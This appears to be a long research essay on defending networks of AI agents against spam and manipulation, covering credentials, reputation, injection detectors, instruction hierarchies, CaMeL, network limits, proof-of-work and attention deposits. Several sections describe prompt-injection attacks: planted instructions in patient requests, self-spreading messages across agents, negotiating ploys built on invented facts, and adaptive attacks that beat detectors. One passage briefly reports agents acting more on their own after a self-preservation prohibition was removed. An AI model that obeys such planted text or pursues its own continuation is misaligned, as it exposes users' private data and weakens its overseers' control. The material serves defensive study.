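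Access is also a problem. According to Particle News, World reports nearly 18 million users, about 0.2% of the world's population. A clinic that required the credential would turn away almost all its patients. World plans to accept passports with chips and government IDs as well, which would reach many more people, but not those without identity documents.

An optional credential, the usual reply to this objection, could become compulsory in practice without anybody deciding that it should. In Friedman and Resnick's own model, people may still use ordinary names, but nobody does because everyone treats those names with suspicion. Friedman and Resnick also list people who have good reasons for anonymity, including whistleblowers and members of AIDS support groups. Separate identifiers for each community protect these people only if they can get a credential.

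The owner of a credential can also lend it to a spammer, just as people solved CAPTCHAs for spammers. Limits per person make this harder. If the clinic accepts five requests a day from each person, a spammer who wants to send 5,000 in a day needs a thousand lenders. An attacker can avoid the need for lenders by taking over agents that belong to real, separate people, which Reid and colleagues count as a form of Sybil attack. A company's agent, such as the clinic's own, may also not have any one person behind it.

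### When the agent behind the record changes

A long, honest record can still mislead. Yu et al. (2008) point out in *SybilGuard* that fake members can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage can far exceed what their good behaviour contributed. Software can behave well for a long time with little effort, so an agent could confirm appointments correctly for a year just to ask for one valuable file. The clinic should therefore not trust an agent with something valuable just because it has handled small tasks well.

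An honest operator can also unintentionally make its agent's record unreliable by switching the agent to a different model. The new model may follow instructions less strictly or fall for manipulation that the old one resisted, so earlier ratings may no longer describe the agent's behavior. A developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* similarly objected to selling rated agents because nothing guarantees the same results after a sale.

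The OpenLife agents behaved very differently after their operators edited their instructions. In late April the team removed a line telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation, along with wording that made them personal assistants, and told them that they were artificial life. The share of messages the agents sent unprompted then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the run, so they cannot attribute the whole rise to this edit. But a peer that had judged the agents by their behaviour in early April would have predicted their behaviour in May poorly, even though their names had not changed.

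The clinic could discount old ratings, as eBay did when it counted only the last six months, or start afresh whenever hardware attestation shows that an agent's program has changed. Starting afresh is safer, but operators update their agents often, and an honest agent would become a newcomer again after every update. The clinic could compromise by keeping the old record for low-risk requests and rebuilding it for the rest, but it would still need to know that the program had changed. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work has not fully solved how to link an agent's user, its code and the responsibility for its actions in a way that others can verify.

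## How can an agent filter messages written to manipulate it?

A spam filter predicts whether the recipient wants a message. If it lets an advertisement through, a person can delete it. An agent faces another danger, because reading a message, even a wanted one, can change what the agent does next. A clinic's agent can read and ignore a spam pitch for billing software, but a patient's appointment request may include a line that her assistant copied from a web page, telling the clinic's agent to list other patients' bookings.

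Identity checks don't catch that line, because the patient is real, her assistant's signature is valid, and she doesn't know the line is there. The self-spreading message on Microsoft's network also reached its victims through colleagues' genuine agents. So an agent has to guard against manipulative content even in messages from senders it has good reason to trust.

Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms. Engineers fixed it by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally good fix, and that defenders can at best make it rarer or less harmful, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers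 found* (2026).

### Detectors

A detector is a small model that reads each incoming text before the agent's model does and scores it from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the agent's software drops the text or stops and asks a person. Detectors are the easiest defence to install because they don't require changing the agent itself.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents actually read, such as calendar entries, payment records and confirmations. Liu ran the correct sequence of actions for each task in two agent benchmarks, without any model or attacker. All the text that came back was therefore harmless, so any alarm was false. Liu then planted attacks in the same places and ran the sequences again.

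The detector PIGuard gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00, which would have stopped a legitimate banking task. The first two columns below show false alarms on the AgentDojo benchmark at each detector's normal threshold. The other columns show the share of attacks caught after Liu adjusted the thresholds so that each detector flagged only 1% of harmless text.

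| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench (customer service) | Caught, BIPIA (emails, tables, code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

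False alarms add up over a task, because an agent reads several texts and one alarm is enough to stop the task. The AgentDojo tasks averaged only 3.5 texts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a task that needs twenty texts would fail about 18% of the time if the alarms were independent.

PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA is misleading, because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught these sentences in τ-bench no more often than ones it hadn't been trained on. Horizon-Labs trained on text laid out the way agents receive it, which seems to matter more than training on a particular attack. A clinic choosing a detector would learn more from running it on a month of the clinic's own harmless messages than from published scores.

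Detectors can also miss most attacks or flag most harmless text. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless text but caught just 8% of injections hidden in outside content, while another caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text. The paper also tested a general-purpose model as the judge, using four wordings of the question. The model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, depending on the wording.

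### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the agent's own model to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI's order is system (the model's provider), developer (whoever built the application), user, and then tool, which covers web pages, emails and anything else the agent fetches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that would satisfy the instructions of source *i*, counting from the top. Then

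*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the clinic, as developer, forbids its agent to release records without a grant. If a message demands records without a grant, the agent can't satisfy both the demand and the clinic's rule, so it ignores the demand. A request to reply in Spanish doesn't conflict with the rule, so the agent replies in Spanish.

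Taken literally, the rule also lets through a planted request that nobody thought to forbid, such as a request to copy the reply to another address. The result also depends on how the software labels a message. If the patient's assistant fetches the clinic's reply as an email, the reply has the lowest rank. But if the clinic's software passes a stranger's message to its model as the user's turn, that message outranks everything the agent fetches.

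To train the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks whose results a short program could check, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model attacked the first and revised each attempt based on whether it had worked. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.1% of conflicts before this training and 94.1% after it, averaged over 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks, it improved from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older model, down from 71%.

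Other models handle conflicting instructions less well. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites one benchmark on which open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that claims of authority, such as expertise, can override the instruction hierarchy, and an agent on an open network will meet many such claims.

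### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because it was tested on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their methods to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

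Both approaches described so far were among the failures. Three of the four detectors let through over 90% of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. Many of the successful messages read like routine office notes, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging much more legitimate text. Attacks on a model trained to resist injection succeeded 2% of the time on the standard test and 96% of the time in this one. That model had trained on attacks prepared in advance. Guo and colleagues, including Nasr, partly addressed this weakness by using an attacker that revised its attempts as training went on.

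Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and in some tests one who could see the detector's score. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less. It didn't know which defence it faced and learned only how often each attempt succeeded. A language model reviewed the earlier attempts, guessed why they had worked or failed, and wrote a new one, six times in all. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, success rates rose like this:

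| Defence | Standard attack | After six rounds of adapting |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (removes suspected instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Attacks got through most often when the user's request was vague. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An attack in such a list can look like one more item. An agent that a company has told to "handle incoming requests" always relies on outside text to decide what to do.

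### How current models do

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a planted marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

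Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has since repeated it with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

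How well newer models resist manipulation depends heavily on where the attack arrives. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted most attacks typed into the chat but failed more often against those arriving through tools and outside content. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. Models are improving, but most of these tests expose one agent to one poisoned text, while an agent on a network exchanges many messages with other agents.

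*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, smaller models fell for prompt injection, while leading ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune. On Microsoft's internal network, agents running on models up to GPT-5 class still passed the self-spreading message along. The marketplace results were therefore no guide to the network. Because the models and the attacks both differed, the comparison doesn't show that the same model was safe in one setting and unsafe in the other.

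Huang and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that human testers would miss. They had a model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating ploys and gave them to a buyer of coffee beans. The seller valued its beans at $4 each and the buyer at $8. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 without the ploys, every deal benefited both sides. With the ploys, some GPT-5 sellers sold at a loss. One ploy cited an invented treaty on coffee prices, and another claimed that the buyer's payment software could not process a higher price.

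A detector trained to find planted instructions may not flag a lie about a treaty. A line of ordinary code that rejects any price below $4 would have prevented all of the seller's losses, however persuasive the buyer was.

### A thousand tries

An attacker whose message fails can send another. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

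1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With one success in a thousand, *p* = 0.001, and a thousand tries give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A defence that blocks 99.9% of attacks protects well against a single attempt but poorly against software that keeps trying. If the defence becomes ten times better, the attacker only has to send ten times as many messages.

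The chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Evidently, some situations resist nearly every attack, while others fail after a few attempts. The success rate against Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface also levels off, reaching 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk to any one target, but 57% is still far too high for an agent that can release medical records.

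An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. In the competition, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If a thousand clinics use the same booking product, an attacker may be able to buy it, test wordings on their own copy and send the clinics only the one that works.

Training an agent on more failed and successful attacks does not necessarily make it better at resisting them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times.

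### CaMeL

Detectors and training are both meant to make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Another approach is to design the system so that little harm results when it does follow one. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models. One makes the plan without ever seeing untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but cannot act.

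Suppose the patient asks her assistant to send her sister Ana a summary of the clinic's latest letter.

1. The planning model receives only the patient's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program:

```
letter  = latest_email(sender="clinic.example")
summary = reader_model("Summarise this letter", letter)
ana     = find_contact("Ana")
send_email(to=ana, body=summary)
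```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the letter under the name `letter` without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model summarises the letter. It has no tools, so it can only return text.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. It knows, for example, that the summary derives from a private letter.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values against the owner's security rules. A rule might say that text derived from private mail may go only to people in her address book.

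If an attacker hides a line in an email asking for a copy of all the user's mail, the model that reads it may be fooled, and the line may even appear in the summary. But the program can't send the attacker any mail because it has no step for sending email.

The attacker can still corrupt the summary, so Ana might read a false appointment date or a link to a fake website. If the program includes a choice, such as phoning Ana only if the letter is urgent, the attacker can also influence which branch the program takes, but can't add a new one.

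Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL reduced the share of 112 professional tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but that it also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of five models.

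Much of the loss arises because the planning model has to write code that handles a letter it hasn't seen. It needs to know in advance what each tool returns, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool's description. Open-ended requests are harder still. If the clinic's letter asks the patient to confirm her date of birth, an assistant that planned only to summarise the letter cannot reply. Similarly, an agent can't do everything on a to-do list if it has to choose its actions before reading the list.

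Milder defenses reduce an agent's task performance less. Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given request, and ROPE blocks sensitive actions whose details don't trace back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, each reduced performance by at most 7 points. With Progent, 7.7% of adaptive attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent still succeeded, compared with 52.4% when the agent was undefended.

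### When a protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when that agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had the information summarised, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

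The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats requests as trusted. The planning model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of the request and added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Every agent followed its own rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when one agent passed it to another.

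Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem can occur in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted text and the agents are flexible enough to pass what they have read to one another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and values such as a summary. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, but it can only refer to the values by name and cannot see their contents. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. Each value is sent with a record of its origin.

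They ran 949 attack cases for each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL scored an average of 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models. The researchers warn that zero successful attacks against GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it is immune, because they tested a fixed set of attacks. For the strongest models, then, the reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that nobody has written yet, but the owner's agent finishes fewer tasks in the meantime.

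Multi-CaMeL also assumes that one party controls all the agents. The clinic can't check that a stranger's software kept instructions and data apart, so it has to treat the whole message as data. It could let a model without tools read the message and return only a few fixed fields, such as the type of request, a date and a patient number. Ordinary code would then check the sender's signature and grant and decide what to do. A planted instruction could make the model fill in the wrong date, but it could not get records released without a valid grant. However, the agent could handle only the requests its designers foresaw.

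SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* says that no mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL or Willison's two-model design. It describes a simpler precaution, the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. The clinic's booking agent reads strangers' messages and changes the calendar, so under this rule it should not have access to the records. A separate agent that never reads strangers' messages could handle them.

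### Limits on the network

Whoever runs a network can also reduce the damage without judging any message's content. The simplest measure is a rate limit, which caps how many messages a sender may send in a given period. If the clinic accepts five messages a day from an unknown sender, a thousand tries take 200 days instead of a few minutes. An attacker with a thousand names can still finish in one day, so the limit should apply to the principal or the domain wherever the clinic can identify one. The clinic should also set aside capacity for known senders. Otherwise an attacker could use up all the capacity and shut everyone else out.

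Limits on what an agent sends matter just as much, because they decide whether a self-spreading message grows or dies out. Suppose each agent that falls for the message forwards it to five others, and 30% of those fall for it. Each victim then creates 1.5 new ones, so a single victim leads to about 58 new victims in the tenth round. If agents may contact only three others, each victim creates 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak ends after about ten victims on average. This works only if many recipients resist. On Microsoft's network, all six agents in the test group complied, and at that rate even one forward per agent keeps the message spreading.

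A hop limit stops a message from being forwarded indefinitely. Each message carries a number that falls by one whenever an agent passes it on, and the network won't deliver the message once the number reaches zero. With a limit of four, a message that every agent forwards to one other reaches four agents and stops. If every agent forwards it to three others, it can still reach 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agents, so the network also needs to limit how many agents each one can forward a message to.

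The network's own servers have to keep the count, because a hijacked agent could reset it. They also have to count new messages that an agent writes in response to an earlier one. In Microsoft's last attack, the go-between wrote its own friendlier request for the colleague's medical details, which a counter attached to the original text would not have counted. A server could instead give each message an agent sends the remaining count of the message the agent was handling. Long but legitimate chains of delegation would also run out, so the network would need a way to grant them more.

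A record of which message led to which helps after an attack begins. When someone reports a harmful message, the operator can trace it to the first sender, find every agent that received a version of it and quarantine them, holding their messages for review until somebody has checked their memory and instructions. The record also shows when apparent agreement has one source. In the smear on Microsoft's network, the operator could have used it to trace the pile-on to a single agent.

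One operator can keep this record on a company's platform, but on an open network each party sees only its own messages. A dishonest relay can also invent a history for the messages it forwards, as it can with email's signed forwarding notes. The full record would also reveal who talks to whom, so a clinic, for example, would have good reason not to publish its part.

### Junk folders that nobody opens

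AgentMail's *Spam & Virus Detection* describes how one mailbox service for agents handles suspicious messages. If an incoming email contains a virus, the service accepts it from the sender's server, then discards it without notifying the sender or the agent. The service stores suspected spam with a "spam" label, but leaves it out when the agent's software requests messages, unless the request specifically includes spam.

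This keeps a lot of junk away from the agent's model without destroying wanted mail. But a person who is expecting a letter may check the spam folder, while an agent whose developer never set the option will not. If a clinic receives 300 messages a day from patients' agents and the filter wrongly hides 1% of them, it loses three requests a day, or about 750 in a working year. Each patient's assistant treats her request as received and may send reminders, which make it look more like a spammer.

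The clinic could have a model without tools read the hidden messages once a day and return only a label for each, such as "appointment request" or "advertisement". Staff could then look at the few that seem genuine. At worst, a planted instruction could make the model mislabel a message.

The clinic could also tell the sender that it has refused a message, so that an honest assistant can phone instead. Attackers can learn from refusals, but Ma and colleagues' attacker needed to know only when an attack had worked, which a thief usually finds out anyway. The stronger attacks on detectors used the detector's exact score. A plain refusal without a score or a reason therefore seems a reasonable compromise, at least for senders whose identity the clinic has verified.

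Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company Tracebit planted "context bombs", short texts designed to trigger an AI model's safety refusals, among decoy credentials in a simulated company cloud network. Attacking agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the texts and 15% of runs with them. Claude Opus 4.8 took full control in 93% of runs without them and in none with them. Tracebit designed the texts to stop intruders, but somebody could plant similar text on a web page that patients' assistants quote. A clinic's agent might then refuse the patients' requests, or its detector might hide them. Removing only the suspect passage would let more of those requests through, although DataFilter, which works that way, missed a third of adaptive attacks.

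## Would making senders pay keep spam out?

Filters and rate limits leave the cost of sending a message close to zero, so spamming can still be worthwhile even when almost every message is blocked or ignored. Several researchers have therefore proposed requiring senders to spend computing time or money on each message.

A tiny charge would have stopped some bulk spam. The pharmacy campaign in *Spamalytics* earned about 0.0008 cents per attempted message, or 0.0033 cents for each one that a mail server accepted. A charge of 0.01 cents per message would have made the campaign lose money by either measure, and someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay under $2 a year.

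The same stamp would not stop phishing. Suppose a thief poses as a patient's assistant, and one request in ten gets a medical file that sells for $50. Each message then earns $5 on average, 50,000 times the price of the stamp. To deter this thief, a stamp would have to cost more than $5, and honest patients would have to pay it too.

### Paying with computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving thousands must not take less work per message than solving one.

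1. The sender's software hashes the message together with the time and the recipient's address.
2. It solves a puzzle based on that hash, which might take ten seconds.
3. It sends the answer along with the message and the time.
4. The recipient's software checks the answer in about a hundredth of a second. It discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too old.

The sender needs a separate answer for each recipient because the recipient's address is part of the hash. Each user would keep a list of correspondents whose mail they accept without a puzzle. Some of the puzzles have a secret shortcut, which allows for wanted bulk mail such as a conference announcement. A central authority would hold the shortcut and use it to solve the puzzles for approved mailings, charging a fee that it could pass on to the recipients.

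Adam Back independently devised Hashcash in 1997, and it needs no authority. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes how the sender's software makes a stamp by hashing a line that contains the recipient's address, the date and a number, changing the number until the hash begins with enough zero bits. Trial and error is the fastest known method. *What is proof-of-work?* (Cook, 2018) explains that a hash starting with *n* zero bits takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find and one to check, so twenty zero bits take about a million attempts. As with nonces, the recipient refuses stamps it has already seen and can forget each one once it expires.

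An attacker could still spend a year making stamps that are all valid on the same day, then flood the recipient on that day. Back proposes requiring each stamp to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that week's lottery numbers. A server that can answer a sender before accepting the message can also set the puzzle itself and make it harder when traffic is heavy.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

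Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, worked out the difficulty in two ways.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message, and at that price the spammer needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each machine. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds.

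A spammer who uses hijacked computers pays nothing for the computing. If spammers control a million machines, holding spam to 1% of legitimate email means limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message has to take 346 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton estimated that an average honest computer sent about 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists. At 346 seconds of computing each, these would take nearly six hours. Many people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the daily limits would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending all their mail. Hourly limits would have affected between 5% and 13%, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending. The puzzle works only if honest senders need vastly less computing than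 spammers do, but the gap was only a factor of four to eight.

Back replied that only introductions need a stamp, since people write mostly to people they know. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the numbers but said that it would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring a puzzle only for messages that a filter flags as suspicious. Most honest senders would then have no puzzle to solve, but those whose messages were wrongly flagged would.

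### Do agents change the calculation?

Charging only for introductions suits agents fairly well. If an hour on one rented processor core costs four cents, a 346-second puzzle costs about 0.4 cents, which a patient's assistant could afford for each new clinic it contacts. An assistant that asks 500 ride services for a quote would need 48 hours on one core, or about $2 to rent enough cores to finish in six minutes. A spammer who also rents would pay roughly 500 times what the pharmacy campaign earned per message. The puzzle still costs nothing to a spammer with hijacked machines, so Laurie and Clayton's second calculation still applies.

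Specialised hardware makes the problem worse. Bitcoin mining also consists of searching for hashes with leading zeros, and chips built for it are very roughly ten million times as fast as one ordinary core. One would solve the 346-second puzzle in about 35 millionths of a second. Existing mining chips compute only Bitcoin's hash, so a mail system could choose a different one, but if the puzzle protected anything valuable, somebody would have a reason to build a chip for it. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) proposes puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between machines. Its puzzle ran only about four times slower on a cheap television set-top box than on a fast workstation. This helps people with slow computers, but spammers could still solve the puzzles on stolen computers.

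Websites have tried a version of this on AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Anubis, an open-source tool that spread in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before it shows the page. With 16 zero bits, the puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes, which a fast program can compute in a few milliseconds. Solving it earns a pass that lasts for days, so a crawler can read thousands of pages after one solution. Many crawlers failed at first because they could not run the puzzle, but in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some could now solve it. The puzzle has to be easy enough for every visitor's phone, so it requires little computing from a crawler.

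### A deposit that the recipient can return

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a deposit, which they called an attention bond. At the clinic it would work like this:

1. The clinic announces the deposit it requires from strangers, say $1.
2. A stranger's agent sends the deposit with its first message. The clinic's server deletes messages that arrive without one.
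3. The clinic reads the message and decides whether to keep the deposit or return it.
4. If the message was welcome, the clinic adds the sender to its list, and later messages need no deposit.

If the clinic keeps a deposit of φ with probability *p*, the sender loses *p*φ on average, so it will send only messages worth more than that to it. The sender knows what is in the message and can often guess whether the clinic wants it, whereas a filter has to work this out from the text. Agreeing to risk $1 therefore suggests that the sender expects to get it back, or that the message is worth the loss.

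Here are some possible senders, with invented values for all but the pill seller:

| Sender | Average value of the message to the sender | Chance that the clinic keeps the $1 | Average cost | Does it send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's assistant asking for an appointment | $20 | 2% | 2 cents | Yes |
| Software firm that writes to every clinic | 50 cents | 95% | 95 cents | No |
| The same firm, writing only to clinics that are changing their billing system | $5 | 50% | 50 cents | Yes |
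| Bulk pill seller | 0.0008 cents | 100% | $1 | No |
| Thief who succeeds one time in ten | $5 | 90% | 90 cents | Yes |

The deposit makes the software firm choose its recipients carefully, but the thief still sends fraudulent requests. When the fraud works, the thief gets the deposit back, because the clinic thinks the request was genuine. To deter this thief, the clinic would have to require a deposit of more than $5.56. The patient's assistant would then lose only about 11 cents on average, but the patient would need to have the full deposit available.

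Deposits are more effective against attackers who need many attempts. If a planted instruction works once in a thousand tries and the clinic notices the failures, the attacker loses about $1,000 in deposits for each success, unless they have already tested the wording on a private copy of the booking software.

A deposit can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose a survey request costs the clinic 10 cents in staff time and is worth $3 to the sender. A perfect filter would block it, but with a deposit the clinic can keep the sender's $1 deposit, leaving the clinic 90 cents better off and the sender $2 better off.

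The clinic may set the deposit too high, though. Loder and colleagues worked out the best average charge for the simple case in which message values are spread evenly over a range:

best for senders and recipient together = *c* − *r*

best for the recipient alone = ½(*v* + *c* − *r*)

Here *c* is the cost of reading a message, *r* is the average benefit to the recipient of a stranger's message, and *v* is the most that any message is worth to its sender, after the cost of sending. Suppose *c* is 10 cents, *r* is 2 cents, and messages are worth between nothing and $1 to their senders. The best charge overall is 8 cents, at which 92% of the messages would still arrive. The clinic would benefit most from charging 54 cents, but then only 46% would arrive.

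### Why a recipient would give the money back

A clinic that kept every patient's deposit would lose patients to clinics that returned theirs. Loder and colleagues rely partly on such competition, and on recipients wanting a reputation for fairness. They concede that some recipients will pretend to want messages to collect the deposits. On an agent network, a fraudster could publish an agent card for a clinic that does not exist, ask for $1, and keep the deposits of a thousand patients' assistants. Sending kept deposits to a charity would remove the motive, but an honest clinic would then get nothing for its time.

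Levine, who wrote the specification for email blocklists, predicted the same fraud in his 2008 blog post *Attention Bonds*. He also expected fake banks that would confirm deposits and never pay them. He was particularly concerned about people in poor countries, since two dollars could be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who might have no bank account to pay it from. A patient whose assistant has no means of payment would have the same problem.

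Lim (2008) objected in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers could defeat the scheme. A hijacked agent with access to its owner's money could likewise pay deposits from the owner's account, up to the limit set by the payment mandate.

Postage may not help recipients judge a message's value, either. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraut and others in which charging for email made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully, but recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

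Email never adopted deposits, and the cost of handling the payments was a large obstacle. Levine estimated that if one email in a hundred involved a deposit, the system would need to process roughly a thousand times as many payments as PayPal, which handled about 500,000 a day in 2008. The first providers to demand deposits would also have lost wanted mail from everyone who had not yet joined. In 2006, Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne predicted that this would reduce fraudulent mail but increase advertising, since companies could pay to get in. Levine argued that once email had reliable authentication, reputation systems would be a more direct way to deal with spam, and the large mail providers took that approach.

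### Agents already pay for web requests

Agents now have some of the payment infrastructure that email lacked. When an agent requests something from a server that uses the x402 payment protocol, the server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the blockchain's fee.

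The headline totals are large, but they include a lot of artificial activity. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced the accounts behind the payments on the Base blockchain. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, did a similar analysis for the blockchain investigators TRM Labs. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses figures from the data firm Artemis, which exclude payments that Artemis identified as fake or as tests.

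| Source | Period | Payments | Total value | What remains after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Already screened |
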